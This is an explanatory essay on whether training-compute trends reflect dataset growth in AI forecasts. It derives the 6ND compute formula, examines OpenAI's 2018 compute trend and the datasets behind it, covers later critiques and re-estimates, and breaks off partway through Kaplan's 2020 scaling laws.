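# Training compute as a stand-in for dataset size in AI forecasts

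## How training compute depends on data

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s measures a chip's speed.) Many forecasts of AI progress take the growth of training compute as their main input. Forecasters extend the trend and estimate what a system could do after that much training. Such a forecast may not include data, the text or images from which a model learns, as a separate input. But the amount of arithmetic depends on how many examples the model processes, so a trend in compute may also reflect a trend in data. Whether it does depends on how one defines data and how developers divide their compute.

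Most of these forecasts now concern language models, which are programs that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A model's predictions depend on its N parameters, which are numbers set by training. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that came next would have had a higher probability. The loss measures the model's error. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 1/p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred.

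Training tokens, D, are all the tokens the model processes, including repeats. Unique data, U, is the number of tokens without repeats. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. For example, a run of four epochs on a billion tokens of text has a U of one billion and a D of four billion.

### Deriving C ≈ 6ND

The usual estimate of training compute, C, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. It comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which derived it for the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

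A transformer consists mostly of matrices, which are tables of parameters, and running it consists mostly of multiplying lists of numbers by those matrices. A matrix with three inputs and two outputs, for example, has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To compute an output, the computer multiplies each input by the parameter linking it to that output and adds the product to a running total. Each parameter therefore requires two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, so all six require twelve. The same ratio holds for a matrix of any size, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to process one token and produce a prediction, which is called the forward pass.

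Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The computer goes through the network from the last layer to the first and does two jobs at every matrix:

- To find the adjustment for a parameter, it multiplies the number that came into that parameter by the error signal on the output side, and adds the product to a total.
- To carry the error signal back to the layer before, it multiplies the signal by the parameter and again adds the product to a total.

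Each job takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs about 4N FLOP per token, twice the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the same derivation in matrix notation. Over D tokens:

C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

Updating the parameters also takes arithmetic, but the computer does it only once per batch, a large group of tokens. In an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla estimate that Adam, a common update method, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 trained on batches of 3.2 million tokens. At that batch size, the update adds a negligible 0.000006 FLOP or so per parameter for each token.

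GPT-3 also makes a convenient worked example. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, calculated from 174.6 billion parameters rather than the rounded figure of 175 billion.

### Where the approximation fails

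The 6ND rule is very accurate for ordinary language models. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compares it with a count of every operation for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND.

The 6ND estimate becomes inaccurate when compute isn't proportional to the number of parameters. One example is attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in its window of text. These comparisons use FLOP but no parameters, and their number grows with the square of the window's length. How To Scale Your Model estimates the ratio of their FLOP to all other FLOP as the window length divided by eight times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). That is two or three percent for GPT-3, which has a window of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288. In a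 model with a width of about 8,000, the comparisons use as much compute as everything else once the window reaches about 64,000 tokens, and 6ND then leaves out half the total.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so N has to count only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which describes a multilingual training dataset, follows this convention for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any token. Using the total in the formula would overstate the model's compute about thirtyfold. For image networks, the formula understates compute, because they apply the same few parameters at every position in a picture and so do far more than 2 FLOP per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends counting connections instead of parameters for these networks.

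Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, chiefly the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because their scaling laws came out cleaner without them. This makes estimates of training compute much too low for very small models. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the estimate is 93.5% too low for a model with 5 million parameters and about 8% too low for one with 900 million. Leaving out these parameters makes little difference at the scale of GPT-3.

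Finally, chips may perform operations that the formula excludes by design. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) explains that the hardware executes these operations but 6ND omits them. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the count from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token without increasing the amount of data processed.

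### Equal compute, different data

A model with half of GPT-3's parameters (87.5 billion) trained on twice as much text (600 billion tokens) would use the same training compute as GPT-3, 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this as a direct trade-off between parameters and tokens within a given compute budget. Calculating the size of the dataset from training compute therefore also requires knowing the size of the model.

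Developers have made such different choices in practice. The table groups models with nearly the same training compute. The figures for Gopher, LaMDA and Chinchilla, three models from Google and DeepMind, come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Those for RoBERTa-Large and the smaller GPT-3 come from the GPT-3 paper, and those for the last two models come from *ÜberWeb*. The final column, tokens per parameter, is D divided by N.

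| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ | 1.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ | 4.9 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ | 19 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 113 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2 trillion | 4.26 × 10²¹ | 5,600 |
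| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 125 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² | 9,000 |

Chinchilla processed four times as many tokens as Gopher on about the same compute, and Llama-3.2-1B nine times as many as DatologyAI's model.

European regulation also uses a compute threshold that models can reach with very different amounts of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide which models count as general-purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes compute as a combined measure of model size and dataset size. A model as large as GPT-3 reaches the threshold after training on about 95 billion tokens, while a model with one billion parameters needs about 17 trillion.

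### Training tokens and unique data

D in the formula is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind the group's database of notable models, makes this explicit by giving compute as 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs. Ten passes over a dataset therefore take as much compute as one pass over a dataset ten times as large.

An image model can process far more images during training than its dataset contains. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 OpenAI analysis that made the growth of training compute widely known, includes a calculation for ResNet, an image classifier. ResNet went through a set of 1.2 million images 128 times. Its training compute therefore reflects about 154 million image presentations, while the dataset contained less than one percent of that number of images.

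Language models also repeat training data, though less. The GPT-3 paper lists five sources of text and how many times training went through each. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and a collection of web pages called WebText2 2.9 times, but covered less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. Assuming training used all of a source before repeating any of it, the 300 billion training tokens included about 238 billion distinct ones. The five sources together held about 500 billion. Any of these three numbers could be called the size of GPT-3's dataset, but only the 300 billion is used to calculate training compute.

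Writers often blur the difference between dataset size and the number of tokens processed in training. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, defines D in its guide to transformer arithmetic as "dataset size, in tokens", which is right only for a single pass. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) more precisely defines D as tokens per training step times the number of steps. Kaplan and colleagues also computed C from batch size and steps, but reserved D for the dataset. Their standard run processed about 131 billion tokens, while their training text held about 22 billion, so the run made nearly six passes.

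Repeated text also improves a model less than new text does. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a formula for predicting loss in which the value of a repeated token decays exponentially, so the effective number of tokens is at most D. Two runs with the same N and D use the same compute, but the one with more repetition will generally learn less.

### What "compute stands in for data" can mean

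People who say a compute forecast already accounts for data may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The arithmetical claim is that the amount of data processed, D, is a factor in training compute, C. This follows from the derivation and needs no historical evidence, but it is a weak claim. It applies to D but not to U, the amount of unique data, because repeated passes over the same data also use compute. It also doesn't imply that D rises when C does. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens. Compute rose about 1,400-fold across the series while D stayed the same.

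Establishing whether training compute and dataset size have grown together requires records of both, and the answer may differ between images and text or between decades. Where they have grown together, a forecaster who extends the compute trend also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that datasets will keep growing as before. If usable text ran short, the past relation between compute and performance could break down even if compute stayed on trend.

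The claim about optimal training concerns how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens. A larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens, so the lowest loss comes from a balance between the two, which researchers call compute-optimal. If this balance shifts in a regular way as budgets grow, a forecaster can convert compute into a data requirement. For example, the 2022 finding that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion implies that a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the training tokens. This is the most useful of the claims for forecasting, but it depends on developers wanting the lowest loss for their training budget, and a developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run will choose a different balance. The token count also equals the amount of unique data only if no data is repeated during training. *Training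 Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found similar splits for web text and computer code, and limits the result to training for no more than one epoch.

### Why forecasters prefer compute

Despite its importance, data is harder to track directly than compute. OpenAI's 2018 analysis named algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI progress, and called the first two "difficult to track" and compute "unusually quantifiable". Data can be labelled pictures, hours of speech, pages of text or games that a program plays against itself. There is no obvious way to convert a picture into an equivalent number of tokens, but the compute used to train on any of these can be counted in FLOP.

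Forecasters can also project compute from spending and prices. The compute a developer can afford is its spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, and there are past data on both. OpenAI used this reasoning to argue that its compute trend might last several more years. It expected new chips to do more arithmetic per dollar, and the largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion a year on hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that developers can estimate compute before training starts and that outsiders can check it. It also warns that newer training methods have weakened the link between training compute and capability.

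Outsiders can check a compute estimate with a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, OpenAI got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ from the hardware. The hardware method needs no information about the dataset, so it is useful for models whose developers publish little, but the resulting figure may come without an estimate of dataset size. Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4, relying on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the run. It puts such estimates in its least certain class, where the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower.

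## The 2018 AI-and-compute trend and the datasets behind it

Before anyone had charted training compute, forecasters disagreed about which input determined the pace of AI progress. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought it was hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that personal computers would have human-equivalent computing power in about forty years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he based his estimate of that power on the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would have to run 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to match the retina. He scaled this up to 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Extrapolating from the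 fall in the price of computing, he expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

Moravec also blamed hardware for AI's slow start. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS. After that, the power available to them doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. He discussed data mainly as something for computers to process. He described a speech recogniser that had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers, and he expected supercomputers at the factory to process large training sets for robots. He did not estimate how large those sets would have to be, in effect assuming that someone would collect them.

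In 2009, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Language researchers had once worked with a corpus of a million words, and in 2006 Google released counts drawn from a trillion words. One of their examples was a program that removes an object from a photograph and fills the gap with pieces of other photographs. It did poorly with thousands of photographs and well with millions. They did not see computing power as an obstacle, because the time needed to build a simple model grows only in proportion to the data and the work is easy to split among machines. That was true of the models they had in mind, which mostly count short sequences of words, but a neural network that grows along with its dataset needs much more computing power.

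In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at six well-known AI breakthroughs, including IBM's chess victory in 1997 and near-human object recognition by Google's GoogLeNet in 2014. For each, he counted how many years earlier the key algorithm had been published and the key dataset had become available. On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. He concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might already be good enough to achieve much more.

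The comparison seriously lacks a column for hardware. If a dataset appeared 18 years after the algorithm that used it, computers had also become about 500 times faster by then, assuming one doubling every two years. Some of the short lags also come from how he dated the data, since a dataset that its owners keep updating always looks new. For Google's 2005 translation system he counted text gathered the same year, and for IBM's quiz program Watson he counted an encyclopedia collection updated the year before.

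### The trend OpenAI measured

GoogLeNet is also one of the 15 systems in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), whose chart is titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of each system and plotted it by date. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, used less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days. By the end of 2017, the largest training runs used over 300,000 times as much.

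Amodei and Hernandez fitted a doubling time of 3.4 months, or roughly a factor of ten every year. Their post originally gave 3.5 months, but the correction hardly affects the trend. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), dated a day after the post, quotes the original wording, which also gave Moore's Law as a doubling every 18 months, under which compute would have grown only 12-fold. The corrected post uses a two-year doubling for Moore's Law and a 7-fold increase.

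OpenAI included only systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. The trend line therefore describes the projects that used the most compute. OpenAI listed several important results that lie far below it, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. That paper's model used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about the same as Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014. OpenAI did not require systems to use a large dataset, or any dataset at all. Most of the 15 systems classify images, but two translate text, one recognises speech and four play games, including the two at the top of the chart, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

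The post counts both labelled examples and interactive environments as data, but measures only compute. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that more compute often complements algorithmic advances, but that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. They didn't say how compute and data are related, so a reader can't tell from the post whether the next tenfold increase in compute would need more examples.

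OpenAI attributed the growth partly to chips becoming faster for their price, but more to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. Xception, a Google image classifier from 2016, trained for a month on 60. By OpenAI's figures, Xception used about 900 times as much compute as AlexNet because it ran on 30 times as many chips, each about 5.4 times as fast, for about 5.5 times as long.

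In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959. Training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, with little sign of the slumps in AI funding. Moravec's thirty years at 1 MIPS describes the speed of the machines on which researchers ran AI programs of all kinds, so it need not contradict this trend. OpenAI estimated the total arithmetic used to train about ten learning systems, and aimed only to get within a factor of ten.

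### Where the dataset appears in the estimates

OpenAI used two methods, and the dataset is visible in only one of them. The first counts operations:

compute = additions and multiplications per example × 3 × unique examples × passes

The factor of 3 accounts for the forward and backward passes, as in C ≈ 6ND, but this formula also works for image and speech networks. DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser, was trained on 12,000 hours of recordings. The network processed 50 slices per second of audio, or 2.16 billion slices in all, and training went through them 20 times. Each slice required about 98 million multiply-add pairs in the forward pass, or 196 million FLOP. With the factor of 3, the total is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The calculation shows both the amount of speech in the dataset and the number of times the network was trained on it.

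The second method, based on hardware, requires assuming what fraction of their peak speed the chips achieve. OpenAI usually assumed a third for graphics chips. For DeepSpeech2 it assumed half, which gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 16 chips running for five days at a peak of 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s each. The two estimates agree well, but the hardware estimate would be the same whether the chips had processed 12,000 hours of speech 20 times or 240,000 hours once.

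OpenAI used the first method for most systems and the second for a significant minority. It printed worked calculations for 11 of the 15 systems. The other four are the two at the top of the chart, GoogLeNet, and a program that plays the video game Dota 2. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend spanning a factor of 300,000. The printed arithmetic has errors of about the same size as that margin. For Seq2Seq, the factors multiply to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the printed total is 7.3 × 10¹⁸.

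OpenAI's compute estimate for Google's 2016 translation system depends mostly on a guess about the size of a private dataset. The system had a research version, trained on public text, and a production version, trained on Google's own data. OpenAI used the research version's known hardware to estimate its training compute at about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. It reasoned that the production version had 100 to 1,000 times as much data but trained for one pass instead of ten, and so processed 10 to 100 times as many examples. It multiplied 2.5 by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, to get the 79 petaflop/s-days shown on the chart.

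### Splitting the trend into its parts

The worked calculations show what grew. The table divides the compute of seven systems into the compute needed to process one example, the number of unique examples, and the number of passes. The entries for AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and the architecture search come from OpenAI's appendix. The translation entry combines the research version's dataset, batch size and training time, from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), with OpenAI's assumptions about the chips. Xception's dataset size comes from *Xception* (2016). AlphaGo Zero's compute and game count come from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018).

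| System | Compute (FLOP) | Cost per example (FLOP) | Unique examples | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 million images | 90 |
| VGG (2014) | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 million images | 74 |
| ResNet (2015) | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 million images | 128 |
| Google translation, public text (2016) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 36 million sentence pairs | about 7 |
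| Xception on Google's images (2016) | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | uncertain | 350 million images | perhaps 3 |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 50,000 images | 640,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1.6 × 10²³ | up to 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.9 million self-play games | games made during training |

Training compute rose about 22-fold from AlexNet to ResNet, while the number of unique images stayed the same. Compute per image rose 15-fold, because ResNet was a much deeper network, and the number of passes over the dataset rose by 40 percent. VGG needed about 18 times AlexNet's compute, even though it processed fewer images in total (89 million against 108 million, counting repeats).

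In translation, by contrast, the dataset did grow, but the compute used per word grew more. Seq2Seq trained on 652 million words, counting both languages, and went through them 7.5 times. Google's research version trained on 36 million sentence pairs for about the same number of passes. If a pair contains around 50 words, that is 1.8 billion words, nearly three times as many. Total training compute rose by a factor of 12 to 20, depending on which of OpenAI's two totals for Seq2Seq one uses.

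### The image dataset that stayed the same size

Google researchers had noticed the pattern in vision before OpenAI published its chart. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) noted that models had become larger and chips faster every year since 2012, while the standard training set was still ImageNet, with about a million labelled images collected around 2011. Their main explanation was that no larger collection had labels checked by people. Laboratories can buy faster chips, but enlarging such a collection requires paying people to look at each new image.

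Larger collections did exist, including a public set of 100 million photographs and Google's own collection, JFT. Researchers in one earlier study had trained on the public set and found that performance levelled off. Sun and colleagues used a version of JFT with 300 million images, which an algorithm had labelled from web pages, links and user behaviour. About a fifth of the labels were wrong. They trained a 101-layer ResNet on these images and then adapted it to other tasks. Accuracy on the ImageNet test rose from 77.5 to 79.2 percent, and the network also became better at locating objects, outlining them and estimating people's poses.

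The gains were logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in images added about the same amount to performance. The larger of two networks also gained more from the extra data. On a standard object-detection test, a network with 50 layers gained 1.87 percent and one with 152 layers gained 3 percent. Sun and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had found a plateau partly because its networks were too small. If so, image researchers who kept enlarging their networks but not their datasets were losing part of the benefit, as were those who enlarged only their datasets.

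Limited compute was another reason to stay with ImageNet. Sun and colleagues trained for two months on 50 chips but ran out of time after four of about ten planned passes over the images. The run used about 8 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's hardware method, 70 times the figure for ResNet on ImageNet.

*Xception* reports training almost the same network on ImageNet and JFT with the same 60 chips, which is close to a controlled comparison. Training took about three days on ImageNet and over a month on JFT. So a dataset nearly 300 times as large led to only about ten times the compute, because training on JFT stopped after a few passes, well before the network had finished learning. The exact number of passes is uncertain. The JFT runs lasted 30 million steps, which is just under three passes if each batch had 32 images, the size Sun and colleagues used. But dividing OpenAI's compute estimate by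 the number of images this implies gives more than six times ResNet's compute per image, which looks too high. Either the batches were larger or the chips ran well below a third of their peak speed, and the hardware method can't distinguish between the two.

Xception is on OpenAI's chart because of its training run on the JFT dataset. That run was an exception to the stagnation in dataset size that Sun and colleagues described. On the chart, ResNet and Xception look like successive steps in one trend, although ResNet was trained on a million images and Xception on 350 million.

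### Compute that reused data or produced it

Above Xception on the chart, the link between compute and collected data becomes weaker still. In neural architecture search, a program proposes a network design, trains a network of that design, and uses its score to propose a better one. The search in OpenAI's calculation trained 12,800 networks, each for 50 passes over the same 50,000 images, for a total of 32 billion image presentations. That is about 300 times as many presentations as AlexNet's training involved. The search used about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, with a dataset one twenty-fourth the size.

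AlphaGo Zero started with no dataset and learned Go by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. To choose a move, the program used its network to search many possible continuations of the game. It then trained the network on the positions that had come up in play, to predict the moves the search had preferred and the eventual winner. More compute therefore meant more games and more careful play in each. Compute produced the data, so a shortage of human games could not have held the program back. The earlier AlphaGo, by contrast, had learned partly from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games between strong human players.

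AlphaGo Zero used about 340,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and how much of that increase came from its dataset depends on how the data is counted. It had no human-made examples. Its 4.9 million self-play games are only four times AlexNet's 1.2 million images, which leaves a factor of 84,000 to be explained by the compute used to produce and learn from each game. If positions are counted instead, at 184 per game, the average for those human games, AlphaGo Zero generated about 900 million. That is 750 times AlexNet's number of images and leaves a factor of about 460. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one of these counts. The figure for compute per game is also an upper limit, because the 4.9 million games come from one self-play run and OpenAI's compute figure may cover a longer one.

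Self-play also requires a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. A computer can generate as many legal games of Go as it has time for, and the rules determine the winner of each. Photographs and ordinary prose had no equivalent in 2018. Extrapolating from the top of OpenAI's chart to language or vision therefore meant going from systems that could make their own data to ones that needed people to supply it.

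### Whether the trend tracked data

Ranking the systems by compute does not rank them by how much unique data they used. AlexNet, VGG and ResNet differ 22-fold in compute but used the same images. The architecture search used far more compute than any of them and far fewer images. Google's production translation system does suggest that compute tracks data, since it had a very large dataset and ranked near the top in compute, but OpenAI had inferred part of its compute from the dataset.

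The number of examples processed tracks compute slightly better. It rose with compute in the architecture search, in Xception's JFT run and, counted in positions, in AlphaGo Zero. But the relation does not hold lower on the chart. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, used the least compute on the chart, about one two-hundredth of AlexNet's, yet it processed 160 million training examples, 1.5 times as many as AlexNet. Its network was tiny and used only about 15 million FLOP per example. Up to 2015, compute in image classification grew almost entirely because networks used more compute per example.

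These comparisons involve few systems, and their training examples (images, words, slices of sound and board positions) have no common unit. They can't establish a rate at which data grew with compute, or rule one out within a single field such as translation. They do show that the 300,000-fold rise in compute can't be read as a 300,000-fold rise in data, or as any fixed fraction of one. The 2018 trend recorded how much compute the most ambitious projects could buy and use, and they used it in very different ways.

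### How long the trend could last and what it implied

Ryan Carey's reply, two months after the post, focused mostly on how long spending could sustain the trend. Carey took the original doubling time of 3.5 months and assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, which he estimated cost about $10 million, a technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A US government willing to spend $200 billion, one percent of national output, would reach its limit in five or six years. New chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy was transformed.

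He then asked what compute would be available by the time the trend ended. One of his milestones was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the estimates he had collected, this is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, within reach in 3.5 years. Carey noted that this compute would be enough for a system to learn as much as an 18-year-old only if it also had an equally efficient learning algorithm, similar built-in knowledge, and "similar data". He did not estimate how hard it would be to supply a machine with the equivalent of a childhood's experience.

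A second milestone partly corrected for this. AI systems learn more slowly than people, and AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, or about 285 years of play at an hour per game. Carey asked how much compute it would take to simulate a brain for 285 years instead of 18, and found that the trend would reach that amount 14 months after the 18-year milestone. This converts a need for more examples into a need for more compute, which is sensible for a program that makes its own examples, but for other tasks someone still has to find 285 years' worth of them. Carey noted that general intelligence would probably take more training examples than Go, but that a system starting with some knowledge might need fewer. AlphaGo, which began with human games, had used about a tenth as many examples as AlphaGo Zero.

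In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post from December 2018, Ben Garfinkel disputed what the trend meant for progress. OpenAI had presented it as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, and Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, had used it to argue that artificial general intelligence might be near. Garfinkel replied that the same figures support the opposite conclusion. People already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012, so if compute had grown much faster than they thought, each unit of growth had achieved less than they thought. For example, someone might have credited the improvement to a 7-fold increase in compute, or fewer than three doublings. If the increase was actually 300,000-fold, the same improvement took 18 doublings. And since growth that fast has to end soon, progress could slow before the systems became very capable.

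Garfinkel pointed out that in other fields, people usually draw the pessimistic conclusion. When spending on drug research rises quickly but the number of new drugs doesn't, for example, observers worry about the field's future. He allowed that if a certain amount of compute, such as that of the human brain, were nearly enough by itself to produce human-level systems, faster growth in compute would bring them sooner, whatever the returns so far. He doubted that anyone could make every step of that case convincing.

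The history of the datasets complicates his argument, because he inferred the return on compute from a period when much of the field trained on the same million images. If the dataset was holding the networks back, compute would have looked less productive than it could be with more data. The JFT results lend this some support, since larger networks gained more from the extra images. But the remedy took a lot of data, as 300 times the images added less than two percentage points on ImageNet. The compute series alone doesn't show whether the return on compute was low in general or low because data had stopped growing.

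### The 2022 re-estimate

The trend slowed before the money to sustain it ran out. According to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold over the same interval. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI published the trend.

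Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, went back to the question with 123 systems instead of 15. They chose systems that had advanced the state of the art and were also notable in some way, for example because other researchers cited them often. Their main results were:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | all | 21.3 months |
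| 2010 to 2022 | regular-scale | 5.7 months |
| September 2015 to 2022 | large-scale | 9.9 months |

The large-scale group starts with AlphaGo in late 2015. Its systems used far more compute than others of their time because large companies had begun to pay for them. Sevilla and colleagues first picked these systems out by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff to match. They say the data can be read in other ways. Moving the cutoff made little difference to the doubling times.

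Sevilla and colleagues also recalculated the trend for OpenAI's period with their larger sample. From September 2012 to December 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months across 31 systems, with a 95 percent range of 2.8 to 6.2 months. So Amodei and Hernandez had measured their own period about right, but their extrapolation failed. One explanation is that a single trend slowed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues preferred another, in which OpenAI's line ran from ordinary systems early in the period to new large-scale systems that used far more compute at the end, so it was steeper than the trend in ordinary systems. With the large-scale systems excluded, compute doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it.

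The systems that made OpenAI's line so steep had the least connection to collected datasets. AlphaGo and its successors make up much of the early large-scale group. Sevilla and colleagues found that a trend through record-setting systems changed noticeably when they left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used more compute than almost any system of the next several years.

The 2022 paper did not measure datasets and left them for later work. It cites an earlier count of parameters by some of the same researchers, which allows a rough estimate of compute per parameter. Across all fields, the number of parameters doubled every 18 to 24 months between 2000 and 2021, or grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 a year. Compute after 2010 grew by a factor of more than 4 a year, so compute per parameter roughly tripled each year. In an ordinary language model, that would mean three times as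 many training tokens each year. In this mixed sample, compute per parameter also depends on image networks that apply each parameter at thousands of positions, repeated passes over the same data, and programs that play millions of games against themselves.

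## 2020: scaling laws that favoured larger models over more data

OpenAI's 2018 post charted compute but gave no rule for how much data to use with it. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published such a rule for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, data or compute. The paper's scaling laws implied that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and only a little for processing more text.

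### The separate power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For a given number of parameters, making a model deeper or wider changed the loss by only a few percent, so they could measure model size by parameter count alone.

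The loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting performance. In a power law, every tenfold increase in the input multiplies the loss by the same factor.

| Limiting quantity | Predicted loss | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Unique data, U, in tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / U)^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
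| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

The three rows describe different kinds of training run. To measure the effect of parameters, the researchers trained models on the whole dataset almost to convergence, the point where more training hardly lowers the loss. For data, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and stopped when its loss on held-out text no longer fell. For compute, they used the best model size for each budget and adjusted for batch size.

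The case for larger models came from how quickly models of different sizes learn. The table's exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters, but this does not by itself favour collecting more text, because the data row applies to a model that has run short of text. A developer short of compute may have to stop training long before that happens.

### The joint formula and the overfitting rule

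Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a single formula for models limited by both size and data:

L(N, U) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_U) + U_c / U]^α_U

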